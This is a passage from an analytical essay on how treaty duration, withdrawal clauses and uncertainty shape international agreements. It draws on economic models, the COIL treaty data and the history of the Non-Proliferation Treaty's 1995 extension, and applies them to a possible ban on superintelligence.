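In *Designing Climate Treaties*, a 2015 policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Harstad proposes commitments that stay in force indefinitely unless all signatories accept a change. He thinks this is a better way to update a treaty than letting it expire. Trade agreements already work roughly like this, since they seldom have expiry dates and governments often renegotiate them. The standing limits should be strict, so that a country that hasn't invested would find them painful and have to ask the others for relief. This gives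 each country a good reason to invest beforehand. Once the investments are in place, the parties can relax the limits by agreement.

A permanent treaty that only a unanimous vote can change solves the investment problem by giving a veto to any state that likes the existing terms. If the coffee exporters of 1962 had adopted permanent quotas under this rule, every African grower wanting a larger share would have needed Brazil's consent. Identical countries would have no reason to worry about such a veto, but it is what worries states in the models that favour fixed terms.

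Harstad's reasoning about climate could also apply to AI. A government complying with a ban on superintelligence might dismantle or convert its largest computing facilities. If the ban then came up for renewal, that government would be worse placed to let the talks fail than a rival that had kept its facilities and research teams ready, so the rival could demand better terms. Foreseeing this, each government would dismantle as little as it could.

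### How duration affects who joins

The same hold-up problem may help a treaty attract members. In standard models of climate agreements, few countries join, because a country that stays out still gets the cleaner air that the members pay for. Under common assumptions, at most three countries join.

In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad's model produces larger coalitions when members choose the treaty's duration after they know who has joined. A large group prefers a long treaty because it avoids hold-up. If a country that was expected to join stays out, the others don't want to lock in a smaller group, so they sign a short agreement and hope that it will join next time. A short agreement discourages investment everywhere, which also hurts the country that stayed out, so that country has a reason to join and get the long treaty.

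In this argument, an indefinite treaty is the reward for wide participation, so it would be a mistake to promise one before knowing who will take part. The threat to withhold it is credible because a small coalition would do better to wait for new members. The threat is weaker against an outsider that doesn't care about the members' investments. A country that wanted to build superintelligence, for instance, might be pleased to see other states invest less in enforcing a ban.

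### Exchanges that need exact performance

Mitchell and Keilbach, who found a use for rigid rules, studied problems that harm some countries much more than others. Suppose German factories dump chemicals into a river and the Dutch suffer downstream. A treaty that relies on punishing polluters would always punish the Germans, so they would refuse to join. The Dutch can instead pay the Germans to stop.

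Flexible terms can ruin an exchange like this. If the Dutch are paying for safe drinking water, they don't get what they paid for when the agreement lets the factories exceed the safe level in a difficult year. If the Dutch can reduce their payments when money is short, the factories have little reason to bear the cost of stopping. Both sides would probably choose exact obligations.

However, strict terms don't have to be permanent. A one-year lease can be as demanding as a thirty-year lease. Early expiry does harm when one side has to perform first. If the factories first build a costly treatment plant and the Dutch pay for it over twenty years, a five-year term lets the Dutch bargain the payments down once the plant exists. So the argument for rigidity supports exact terms in any exchange of this kind, but it supports long terms only where the burden comes early. Many forms of disarmament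 are like this, since destroying a capability is usually quicker than rebuilding it.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

The fixed-term models assume that states cannot predict how the gains from cooperation will be divided. The "veil of uncertainty" argument makes the same assumption but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. People who don't know where they will stand under a rule have reason to choose one they could accept from any position, which makes agreement easier. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the argument in 1985 to explain how people agree on constitutions, and the political scientist Oran Young later applied it to environmental treaties. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003) reviews both versions.

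Governments are less sure how a longer treaty will affect them, because they have a fair idea of where they will stand next year but much less idea of where they will stand in thirty years. Negotiators drafting a one-year treaty may therefore know which states will gain and which will lose, while those drafting a permanent one have to consider that their own state could gain or lose.

The earlier example of two states resetting an 8 to 2 division of 10 units shows where this argument conflicts with the case for fixed terms. The states could agree at the outset that whoever receives 8 will hand over 3. Each would then have 5 units in every period, including the first, without renegotiating. Both would accept this rule before they knew which of them would receive 8. A fixed term delays the bargain until they know, and by then the state receiving 8 would agree to share only if losing the treaty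 would be worse.

Kolstad describes a model by Na and Shin (1998) with the same pattern. All three countries in the model have reason to stay in the agreement if they negotiate before learning their own costs and benefits, but one or more may have an incentive to leave if they negotiate afterwards.

Koremenos's learning model reaches a different result because of two of its assumptions. The first is that writing a treaty to cover every contingency is impractical, which rules out promising in advance to hand over 3 units. Without this assumption, states don't need a fixed term. The second is that renegotiation restores the original division, so the winner gives up its advantage when the term ends. If it doesn't, a fixed term offers the loser little protection. The veil argument also assumes that the winner will keep handing over units after it learns that it has won.

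Every government must also be unsure where it stands, because one that privately thinks it is ahead has no reason to choose a rule that would be fair to those behind.

The effect of uncertainty may also depend on what states are uncertain about. Young's argument is about uncertainty over who will gain. Keisuke Iida argued in 1993 that states behave differently when they don't understand how the world works, and that such uncertainty discourages cooperation. Richard Cooper's history of international agreements on disease supports Iida. Cooper concluded that governments were unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs were certain and the benefits were not.

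Kolstad used a model to study how uncertainty affects the size of a coalition. Each country in the model either pollutes or abates (cuts its pollution). The ratio γ is the damage that a unit of pollution does to each country, divided by the cost of avoiding that unit. The members of a treaty abate only if *n*γ is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of members. The stable size is the smallest whole number *n* that meets this condition, because if any member left a coalition of that size, the others would stop abating. A larger coalition isn't stable, because a member could leave and the others would still abate.

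Suppose, again with invented numbers, that γ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.083. How many countries join depends on what governments know and when they learn it:

| What governments know about γ | Members |
|---|---|
| The true value, before joining | 3 or 13 (8 on average) |
| Only the average, about 0.24 | 5 |
| The true value, after joining but before deciding whether to pollute | 3 |

Uncertainty shrinks the coalition from an average of 8 to 5, and the prospect of learning how serious the problem is shrinks it further. With learning, a coalition of 13 is unstable because a member that leaves still has an even chance that the problem will prove serious enough for the other 12 to keep abating. But learning doesn't always shrink the coalition. If the serious case has only a one in ten chance, a coalition of 13 can hold, compared with 9 without learning, although a coalition of 3 is also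 possible.

Kolstad gets the same results when γ can differ between countries, so that nobody knows who will benefit most. This counts against Young's claim that such uncertainty generally helps, but not decisively. As Kolstad notes, Young's point was that countries should commit before they learn, and in this model they have only one chance to commit. The model also assumes that countries are indifferent to risk, whereas a cautious government might value the protection of a fair rule.

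### Why a long horizon slows the talks

Fearon's argument that a long future makes states bargain harder is the main counterweight to the case for indefinite duration.

In his model, two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but disagree about which deal is better. Each waits for the other to give way, and both are worse off without cooperation while they wait. Once they settle, each could gain briefly by cheating, so the deal has to be enforceable. It is easier to enforce if the states care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it, and would suffer badly if cooperation collapsed. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break it.

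If the states don't settle at once, their average wait is

*t* = (*x* − *y*) / *r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]

Here *x* − *y* is the difference between the two deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, so a lower *r* means they care more about later years. In Fearon's example the difference is 1, each state's cost is 5 and *r* is 10 per cent. The average wait is then one year, with a 63 per cent chance of a deal within that year. If *r* falls to 5 per cent, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of a deal in the first year drops to about 39 per cent. These figures are for the slowest of the model's possible outcomes.

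By the same logic, states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived, because holding out for better terms wastes a larger share of them. Fearon finds some rough support for this. Governments can often agree quickly to intervene together in currency markets, whereas Japan and Russia have spent decades disputing the Kuril islands, where both would expect a settlement to be permanent.

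Fearon interprets the early Cold War arms race similarly. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this superiority gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which it should not give up for little in return. Fearon takes this to mean that Dulles wanted the race to end but expected better terms if he waited. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials preferred an unlimited race to any deal they could realistically get.

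The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and then the theory gives no clear answer. States that know each other's interests should settle immediately, while those that don't may settle quickly or hold out for years. The gains a state wins in bargaining also may not disappear when the treaty expires. If negotiators expect the first term's quotas to become the starting point for the second, they may fight over a five-year treaty almost as hard as over a permanent one.

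Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff tested Fearon's prediction in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (*International Organization*, 2015). They compared how long bargaining had lasted for a random sample of agreements on different issues. Agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or that the parties otherwise expected to be short.

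This supports Fearon, though it doesn't prove that having an end date shortened the negotiations. Governments may choose indefinite duration for their most important problems, which would take longer to negotiate anyway. A sample of agreements also leaves out negotiations that failed. If talks on permanent treaties fail more often, the comparison understates how much harder permanence makes it to reach agreement.

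Bearce and colleagues conclude that negotiators face a choice between speed and durability. A faster first negotiation doesn't necessarily mean less negotiating overall. If an indefinite treaty takes four years to negotiate and a fixed-term treaty takes two, a single two-year renewal makes the totals equal. But governments can negotiate a renewal while the old terms are still in force, whereas nothing restrains them while they negotiate a first treaty. For a ban on superintelligence, two more years of initial talks would mean two more years of development.

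Another danger of renewals is that parties may wait until the last minute to agree. Simsek and Yildiz (2014) call this the "deadline effect" and show that optimism about one's own future bargaining power can produce it, and that elections can cause a similar delay. Fearon notes that in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, they let such deadlines pass. A treaty that expires every five years would regularly invite this brinkmanship, and sooner or later the parties might miss the date.

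### Withdrawal in place of expiry

If the only aim is to limit losses from a bad bargain, a right to withdraw protects a state better than an end date does. Suppose that the state in the earlier example, which gets 2 units a year under a treaty and could get 3 outside it, discovers this after one year. If it is in a ten-year treaty with no exit clause and keeps its promise, it will lose 9 units over the remaining term, but it will lose only 1 if it is in an indefinite treaty that it can leave on twelve months' notice.

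Helfer argues that a right to withdraw can also encourage states to join treaties, and to accept more demanding ones, because they know they can leave if things go badly.

But easy exit weakens the commitment that made indefinite duration attractive. Under a fixed term, a party that has invested in compliance is most exposed to hold-up when the term is about to end. If any partner can leave on a year's notice, that partner can threaten to leave at any time unless it gets better terms. Ideally, leaving would be easy for a state that is really losing from the treaty and hard for one that is only bargaining. Drafters can't reliably tell the two apart, so they use rough substitutes such as long notice periods and an initial period in which nobody may leave.

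A withdrawal clause also does less than an expiry date to correct an unfair division, because a large treaty usually survives one party's departure. When one loser threatens to withdraw, the winners need to share only if they believe the threat and would be worse off without that state. The United States could pressure international organisations this way, but a small coffee exporter could not. In a superintelligence ban, a right to withdraw would give similar leverage to the few states that could build the technology, because the ban would be worth little without them. Few other states could win better terms by threatening to leave.

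## Do the treaty data link uncertainty to fixed terms?

In the models, uncertainty gives governments reasons both to want an end date and to avoid one, so several researchers have looked at what governments wrote into their treaties. Most of the tests suggest that fixed terms are more common where the parties could not predict who would gain. However, the best-known regression used a crude measure of uncertainty, and a later reanalysis found the link only between pairs of states that already had agreements with each other. A first treaty on superintelligence between rival powers might well fall outside that group.

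### The case studies of 2001

Koremenos and colleagues published their conjectures alongside eight studies by other scholars, on subjects ranging from airline regulation to NATO. Five of the studies supported the conjecture that flexibility rises with uncertainty about the state of the world, and none contradicted it. Three supported the link between flexibility and the distribution problem, and one, James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war, contradicted it. Morrow still found some flexibility in those treaties, because states could attach reservations when they ratified.

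But flexibility covers much more than expiry dates. Thomas Oatley wrote about European trade and payments after the Second World War, John Richards about airlines, and Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner about trade agreements. They all described ways to adjust terms within an institution that continued. Walter Mattli wrote about companies choosing where to take their disputes, not about governments. A government may want to suspend a tariff commitment during a slump and still dislike the prospect of the whole trade agreement lapsing. The five successes are therefore rather weak evidence about fixed terms.

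The case studies also have a selection problem, which the editors admit in a footnote. They asked each contributor to concentrate on the conjectures that suited the case. To show that uncertainty leads to flexibility, one must also look for cases where uncertain states chose rigid terms. A study that picks a flexible institution and finds uncertainty behind it leaves those cases out. In the editors' defence, they wrote the conjectures before the case studies began and asked contributors to look especially hard for negative findings. They later dropped two conjectures, one with weak support and one with strong support, so they weren't simply discarding failures.

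The same article contains an early result from a random sample of 149 agreements, in which 24 per cent of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 per cent of economic ones. The editors used this result against Wendt's suggestion that states prefer rigid rules in human rights, and it is a fair answer. It also shows why it's risky to treat flexibility as one thing, because economic agreements rarely have escape clauses but most often have end dates.

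### The 2005 regression

Drawing treaties at random deals with part of the selection problem, since the researcher no longer picks cases that fit. Koremenos did this in 2005 with 145 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She used a probit model, a type of regression for outcomes that can only be yes or no. Reduced to her three predictions, such a model looks like this:

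*P*(fixed term) = Φ(*a* + *bU* + *cR* − *dK*)

*U* stands for uncertainty, *R* for the states' risk aversion and *K* for the cost of renegotiating. The expression in brackets is a score, and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns it into a probability. A score of −1 gives a 16 per cent chance of a fixed term, 0 gives 50 per cent, and 1 gives 84 per cent. The theory predicts that *b*, *c* and *d* are all positive, and Koremenos reports that the data strongly supported all three predictions.

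The weak point is her measure of *U*. She coded uncertainty by issue area and classed security as low. When every agreement in a field gets the same code, comparing uncertain agreements with predictable ones amounts to comparing fields. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 commodity agreements have fixed terms and only 50 of 100 security agreements do. In the regression, uncertainty will appear to make fixed terms more likely. The result would be the same if commodity negotiators were just in the habit of writing five-year agreements, or if commodity agreements were easier to renegotiate in some way that *K* does not measure.

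Koremenos found no link between uncertainty and withdrawal clauses. This counts against the argument that a right to leave can serve the purpose of an end date. If governments saw withdrawal clauses as insurance against a bad division of gains, we would expect more of them in uncertain fields. But most agreements have such a clause whatever their subject, which leaves little variation for uncertainty to explain. The details of the clause may matter more than its presence. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, says that states systematically vary the notice period and the time that must pass before anyone can use the clause. A yes-or-no variable treats a clause that requires a five-year wait and then a year's notice the same as one that allows exit next month.

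### What happens when the parties have a history

Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam reanalysed this evidence in *Design in Context* (2014). They criticised the coding by issue area and asked whether it mattered that two states had made agreements with each other before. Earlier work had mostly treated each treaty as if its parties had no shared history.

In a study of 101 bilateral treaties, states with more prior agreements were more likely to choose a fixed term for the next one. Uncertainty also raised the chance of a fixed term when the pair had earlier agreements, but made no detectable difference when they had none.

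A regression can capture this pattern by letting the effect of uncertainty depend on the number of earlier agreements, *N*:

score = *a* + *bU* + *eN* + *f*(*U* × *N*)

When *U* rises from 0 to 1, the score rises by *b* + *fN*. Suppose, using numbers I chose only to show the pattern, that *b* is zero and *f* is 0.2. Uncertainty then has no effect on a pair with no earlier agreements, but it adds 1 to the score of a pair with five, which is enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of a fixed term to 84 per cent. A regression that leaves out *N* will give some average of these two effects, which is wrong for both pairs.

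A plausible reason for the pattern is that a fixed term protects a state only if something acceptable is likely to follow it. Two governments that have renewed a fisheries agreement three times can be fairly confident of a fourth renewal. Without such a record, they may worry that cooperation will end with the treaty, and so see an end date more as a risk than as a protection.

Reverse causation could explain part of the result. States that use fixed terms have to keep signing new agreements, so a habit of fixed terms could produce a long treaty history rather than result from it. By 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan had three earlier food-aid agreements because each had been short. But this doesn't explain why uncertainty had no visible effect on pairs of states without a history. If the theory held everywhere, uncertain states would choose a fixed term the first time as well.

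I would not put much weight on the exact figures, since 101 treaties are few to divide by both uncertainty and history. Failing to detect an effect among pairs with no earlier agreements also does not show that there is none.

Even so, both criticisms matter for a treaty on superintelligence. It would be a security treaty, and the 2005 coding classed security as low in uncertainty. That regression therefore had no security agreements in its high-uncertainty group, where an AI ban would presumably belong. Its main result came from other fields, so applying that result to AI means assuming that governments respond to uncertainty about the military balance as they do to uncertainty about a coffee harvest.

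The ban would also be the first of its kind. The United States and China have signed many agreements with each other, so they have a relevant history if general experience of dealing with the other government counts. But if the history must show that both sides will renew limits on an important strategic technology, a first treaty has none. In that case, the reanalysis gives no reason to expect uncertainty to push the parties towards a fixed term. They might still reject an indefinite term, because they could also sign nothing.

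### How COIL measures uncertainty

COIL meets the first criticism fairly well. Koremenos described its methods in a 2009 working paper, when COIL had 145 agreements. It later grew to 234. She started from the UN's published series of registered treaties, which then held more than 50,000 agreements. She listed the agreements under chosen subject headings, put them in random order and worked down the list. She left out agreements between a state and an international organisation, those too vague for anyone to see whether a party was complying, and those that only carried out an earlier agreement.

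One group of coders answered more than 500 questions about what each treaty contained. At least two people coded each agreement independently, and they typically disagreed on about 4 per cent of the questions. A separate group, which included Koremenos, judged what problems the parties had been trying to solve. That group relied on background research and the treaty's substantive aims, and was not supposed to use the treaty's procedural clauses. The separation matters because a coder who sees a five-year term might otherwise conclude that the parties must have been uncertain.

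The coders now judged uncertainty agreement by agreement. In the 2009 sample they found uncertainty about the state of the world in 66 per cent of agreements:

| Issue area | Agreements in the 2009 sample | Share with uncertainty about the state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 71 | 80% |
| Environment | 25 | 48% |
| Human rights | 24 | 43% |
| Security | 25 | 68% |

Under this coding, about 17 of the 25 security agreements involved uncertainty, whereas the 2005 method classed the whole security field as low in uncertainty. The newer method is clearly better, so the 2005 regression probably put many security agreements in the wrong group.

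An example from the working paper shows what the coders were looking for. In 1974 Denmark and Sweden agreed to protect the Oresund, the strait between them, from pollution. They didn't know how polluted the water already was or where in the strait it renewed slowly. Later research could lead to stricter rules on farm waste and ferries, which would change each country's costs. This is very close to what the theory means by uncertainty.

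The second example is an investment treaty that France and Mauritius signed in 1973. The coders noted that in 1961 the economist James Meade had predicted economic and political trouble for Mauritius, which depended on sugar and had a fast-growing, ethnically divided population. They concluded that neither party could be sure how cooperation on investment would develop. That's reasonable, but by that standard almost any treaty with a poor, newly independent state would count as uncertain.

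Random errors in such judgements make the theory look weaker than it is. Suppose that 80 per cent of truly uncertain agreements have fixed terms and 40 per cent of the others do, and that the two groups are equally large. If coders put a fifth of each group in the wrong category, the shares they observe will be 72 and 48 per cent, and the gap will shrink from 40 points to 24. Errors that weren't random would be more worrying. Koremenos developed the theory, coded cooperation problems and settled disagreements over the coding of treaty clauses, so the two halves of the data were not kept completely separate.

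Another difficulty is that the data count two different conditions as high uncertainty. According to Koremenos's 2019 essay on duration, coders had to argue either that shocks could substantially change the distribution of gains over time, or that there was great uncertainty about how the agreement would work in practice. The first condition comes from the insurance model and the second from the learning model. A link between this variable and fixed terms therefore supports both models equally, and we cannot use it to determine which is right about what should follow the first term.

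### What COIL finds

In the full sample, which covers 1925 to 2004, coders found uncertainty in 60 per cent of agreements, and most agreements had fixed terms. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book, reports fixed terms in more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Those shares are close to the shares of agreements with uncertainty in the 2009 sample, which were 80 and 48 per cent. The match is encouraging, but it is again a comparison between fields, and the two sets of figures come from different versions of the data.

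A more informative test would compare agreements within a single field, such as whether uncertain security agreements have fixed terms more often than predictable ones. The 2009 sample is too small for that. If 12 of its 17 uncertain security agreements and 4 of the other 8 had fixed terms (invented figures again), the shares would be 71 and 50 per cent, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

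Koremenos wrote in 2019 that tests on many agreements strongly support the prediction that fixed terms are the best choice when uncertainty is high. The essay doesn't give the size of the effect, but it does compare executive agreements with formal treaties among the 76 agreements in the sample that included the United States. The executive agreements were far more likely to involve uncertainty and far more likely to have a fixed term, and both differences were statistically significant. The executive agreements were also far more likely to be bilateral, so some of the difference in duration may come from the number of states involved.

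COIL does less to answer the second criticism, about states with a history. Koremenos's 2016 book includes tests of how sensitive the duration results are to changes in method, but its index has no entry for Copelovitch or Tonya Putnam, which suggests that the book does not discuss their findings at length. Copelovitch and Putnam's result is still the more relevant one for a first treaty between rivals.

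The security agreements are also an odd guide to a ban on superintelligence. Koremenos notes that many of them carry out the Mutual Security Act of 1951, an American law on aid to friendly countries. The sample contains almost all of the major arms control agreements, but it mixes them with arrangements between a patron and its allies. In the 2009 version, coders found uncertainty about behaviour, such as fear of secret cheating, in only 2 of 25 security agreements (8 per cent). In an AI ban between rivals, at least one side would almost certainly worry about cheating.

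Disarmament agreements also seem to differ from other security agreements in how they are monitored. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that international organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63 per cent of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. An average duration for all security agreements would therefore be a poor guide to how states limit weapons.

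### Counting the same cooperation several times

COIL counts a treaty once if states extend it, but counts a renegotiated version as a separate agreement. This is sensible for studying treaty texts, but it makes fixed terms look more popular than they are.

Suppose 200 pairs of states cooperate for twenty years. In 100 pairs, the states are uncertain about their gains, and 60 of these pairs choose five-year terms. In the other 100, the gains are more predictable, and 30 pairs choose five-year terms. Each pair with five-year terms negotiates four agreements over the period, while each of the remaining 110 pairs signs one indefinite treaty. The treaty series therefore contains 360 fixed-term agreements and 110 indefinite ones. In a random sample of these agreements, about 77 per cent would have fixed terms, although 55 per cent of the pairs chose indefinite duration.

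Fixed terms are still linked to uncertainty in this example, where 86 per cent of the uncertain pairs' agreements have them, compared with 63 per cent of the others'. But if the uncertain pairs also chose shorter terms, as the insurance model predicts, they would sign more agreements, and counting each one separately would create some of the gap. The finding that a typical agreement has a fixed term therefore describes the documents states sign, and doesn't show that most international cooperation is time-limited. It gives a diplomat no particular reason to think that an indefinite ban would be unusual.

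### Learning from investment disputes

The learning model's central assumption is that governments learn after they sign a treaty, but treaty texts show only what governments chose at the start. Some evidence on whether they learn comes from bilateral investment treaties, many of which let a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (2018), Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson studied when governments renegotiate these treaties.

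They found that governments were more likely to renegotiate after investors had brought arbitration claims against them. Many had apparently signed with only a vague idea of the burdens the treaties could impose. Consistent with the experience-good idea, governments learned from a claim how tribunals would read the treaty's broad promises and how much freedom to regulate they had given up.

The study supports the claim that states learn, but it also suggests that they may not need an end date to act on what they learn. Investment treaties typically run for an initial period of ten years or more and then continue unless a party ends them. Governments reopened many of them because a dispute had gone badly, not because a term had run out. A party to an indefinite treaty could do the same if its partner were willing to talk.

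Investment disputes are also unusually informative, because a tribunal names a sum of money and the government knows which treaty caused the loss. After five years under a superintelligence ban, by contrast, a government would know that nobody had built superintelligence, but not who would have built it first without the ban, which it would need to know to work out whether it had gained or lost. In Koremenos's terms, the ban would be a very noisy treaty, so a short trial would be worth little.

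### The treaties nobody signed

Every study of treaty texts is limited to negotiations that succeeded. Koremenos writes that states may fail to cooperate at all if uncertainty is great and they don't trust each other's long-term intentions. Those failures leave no text to code. Her 2016 book includes a selection model, which tries to account for unseen influences on which cases enter the data. Such a model has to make assumptions about those influences, and it can't recover the terms that failed negotiations would have produced.

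Signed treaties leave out failed negotiations, which could change what the results mean. Suppose 100 pairs of uncertain states negotiate and 50 reach agreement, 40 of them with fixed terms. A researcher looking at the signed treaties will find that 80 per cent have fixed terms. The other 50 talks may have failed because one side insisted on indefinite duration, in which case an end date would have rescued many of them. Or those states may have considered an end date and still refused, because neither side trusted the other to comply for even five years. The signed treaties would look the same in both cases, but the lessons for a superintelligence ban would be opposite, since a fixed term would bring in reluctant governments in the first case and would give up permanence without winning them over in the second.

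Selection can also hide how often indefinite terms prevent agreement. Suppose 100 draft treaties were randomly split into 50 with fixed terms and 50 with indefinite terms, and uncertain governments signed all of the fixed-term drafts but only 25 of the indefinite ones. Two thirds of the signed treaties would then have fixed terms. A researcher looking only at signed treaties would see a moderate preference for end dates and might not guess that half of the indefinite drafts had failed.

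Estimating how often governments turn down open-ended commitments would require a list of serious proposals, including the rejected ones, with the terms on offer and the reasons for refusal. COIL wasn't built to provide this. Diplomatic archives are a better source, and for arms control they are fairly rich, because governments often recorded what durations they proposed, what the other side wanted, and what each gave up to reach agreement.

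## How weapons treaties have set their terms

The governments that negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, argued at length about how long it should last and left a good record of what each side wanted. The treaty is a fairly close precedent for a superintelligence ban because most states had to decide whether to give up a powerful technology when they could only guess at the consequences.

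The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them, and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology.

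### Who objected to a permanent treaty

The talks began in 1962 and took six years. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts, and in 1967 both still wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. West Germany and Italy led the opposition to this, and many other states without nuclear weapons shared their doubts.

Some of these doubts concerned security. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) note that the Germans and Italians feared NATO might dissolve. If it did, a permanent promise would still bind them after they had lost the alliance that made it safe to give. Both also wanted to keep open the possibility of nuclear weapons under joint European control. The treaty's disarmament clause raised another problem. If the United States reduced its arsenal, its pledge to defend its allies with nuclear weapons would become less believable, and the allies would have more reason to want their own.

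The case study in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* also describes economic and political worries. Nobody knew whether inspectors could separate civilian from military uses of nuclear energy without holding back civilian industry. Japanese companies thought they might have to shut down plants for inspections. Members might also face tighter controls than non-members that bought the same equipment. Italy worried that European unification would become impossible if a treaty permanently ranked Britain and France above Italy and Germany.

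Koremenos explains the split by how much each group could lose. At worst, the nuclear powers would discover that they had spent a lot of money on useless weapons. A state without nuclear weapons could find itself defenceless among neighbours that had them, so it had more reason to want a short commitment.

Roberto Caracciolo, Italy's negotiator, told the conference that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". He thought a promise so remote from experience would weaken the treaty. Supporters of unlimited duration replied that governments that knew when the treaty would end would feel pressure to have nuclear weapons by then. They also wanted the treaty to last long enough for other disarmament agreements to build on it.

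### Twenty-five years, then a vote

Caracciolo proposed a fixed term, its length to be decided, after which the treaty would renew automatically for every party that had not given six months' notice. The American and Soviet chairmen of the talks accepted the initial term but had the parties decide together, rather than individually, what would follow it. Under Article X, the parties would meet after twenty-five years and decide by majority whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

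This was a weaker protection than an ordinary fixed term, under which the treaty ends if the parties don't agree to extend it, whereas Article X listed only ways of continuing. Some developing countries still claimed that the treaty would lapse automatically in 1995. Graham rejected this claim in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, citing the treaty's text and negotiating history, though as an American arms control official he was hardly neutral.

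The parties also had little chance of changing the treaty's obligations in 1995, because an amendment needed the support of a majority that included every nuclear-weapon state. Dissatisfied members could bargain over the length of the extension, but they could not use the end of the term to force new obligations into the treaty.

A member that lost the vote could still withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the drafters wrote both the withdrawal clause and the extension clause with Italy and West Germany particularly in mind. If these governments had thought the right to leave protected them enough, they would have had little reason to insist on a fixed term as well. A departing state must explain its decision to the UN Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate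 the treaty, discuss what the other parties could do if they found the explanation inadequate.

### What the parties had learned by 1995

The treaty required a conference after five years to review how it was working, and it let a majority of the parties call another every five years after that. The 1980 conference ended without a final document because the parties disagreed about access to civilian technology and about disarmament.

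By 1985 the argument over technology had largely faded. Lewis Dunn, an American official, reported that since 1980 all new US nuclear cooperation agreements with non-nuclear states had been with members of the treaty or of its Latin American counterpart. Virtually all US exports of enriched uranium had gone to treaty members. Joining had therefore not put states at a disadvantage compared with outsiders.

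Other worries had proved unfounded. France and Germany had become suppliers of nuclear technology, so buyers depended less on the United States. The treaty had promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but the nuclear powers had found that these were of no use to anyone. European integration had gone ahead even though some European states had nuclear weapons and others did not. Almost every state had joined the treaty, which reduced the danger that a state would give up nuclear weapons only to see its neighbours acquire them.

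All this fits the learning model well. The length of the trial also fits, since the treaty's effects on a country's security and growth were hard to distinguish from those of other causes.

The members learned less about disarmament. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* records that of the four reviews before 1995, only those of 1975 and 1985 produced a substantive final declaration. The German and Italian fear about NATO doesn't fit the learning model either. NATO's survival until 1995 was reassuring, but it didn't prove that the alliance would last another twenty-five years. On Koremenos's insurance model, this continuing risk from outside the treaty was a reason to want another fixed term. Yet by 1995 US allies were campaigning for permanence.

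### Learning or pressure?

The extension conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, tallied the opening statements:

| Position on extension | States |
|---|---|
| Indefinite and unconditional | 35 |
| Indefinite, without the word "unconditional" | 43 |
| No preference | 18 |
| Some other proposal | 10 |
| Against indefinite extension unless every state joined | 7 |
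| Against indefinite extension | 3 |

The first two groups came to 78 states, about two thirds of those counted but short of the majority Article X required, since the treaty had more than 160 parties. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The decision recorded that a majority existed for indefinite extension, so governments that disliked the result did not have to say they agreed with it.

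Koremenos considers it powerful evidence of learning that nearly all the parties arrived wanting some kind of extension. The main alternative to permanence was a series of twenty-five-year periods. In her account, the parties chose permanence because of a Canadian argument that a permanent treaty would hold the nuclear powers permanently to their promise to disarm.

Other accounts emphasise power. The Acronym Institute describes how the United States, Russia and their allies vigorously promoted the extension for years. Bunn (1994), writing before the conference, discussed what the treaty's strongest supporters could offer sceptical members to win their votes. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) connects the extension with American foreign policy after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal.

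Similar bargaining had also helped to build the treaty's membership. Verdier argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) that the superpowers bribed and threatened some of their clients into joining. South Korea's planned purchase of a French plant that could separate plutonium fell through after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country.

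In Verdier's model, two rivals each decide whether to give up nuclear weapons. A state that gives them up while its rival arms loses *z*, which is larger when the rivalry is more intense. If both arm, each pays only the cost of the weapons, *c*. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for refusing. A state joins and complies if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

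Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the weapons cost a state 2 units and the treaty's rewards and penalties add up to another 2. A state whose rivalry makes the weapons worth 4 will join without further inducement. If the rivalry makes them worth 5, the state needs 1 more unit, perhaps in the form of a security guarantee. If it makes them worth 10, the nuclear powers may find it easier to leave that state out and punish it.

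Verdier's model explains why states joined, not how they voted in 1995. But it shows that a state may support a treaty because it values the side deals or fears the penalties, so its support doesn't prove that it has learned to value the treaty itself.

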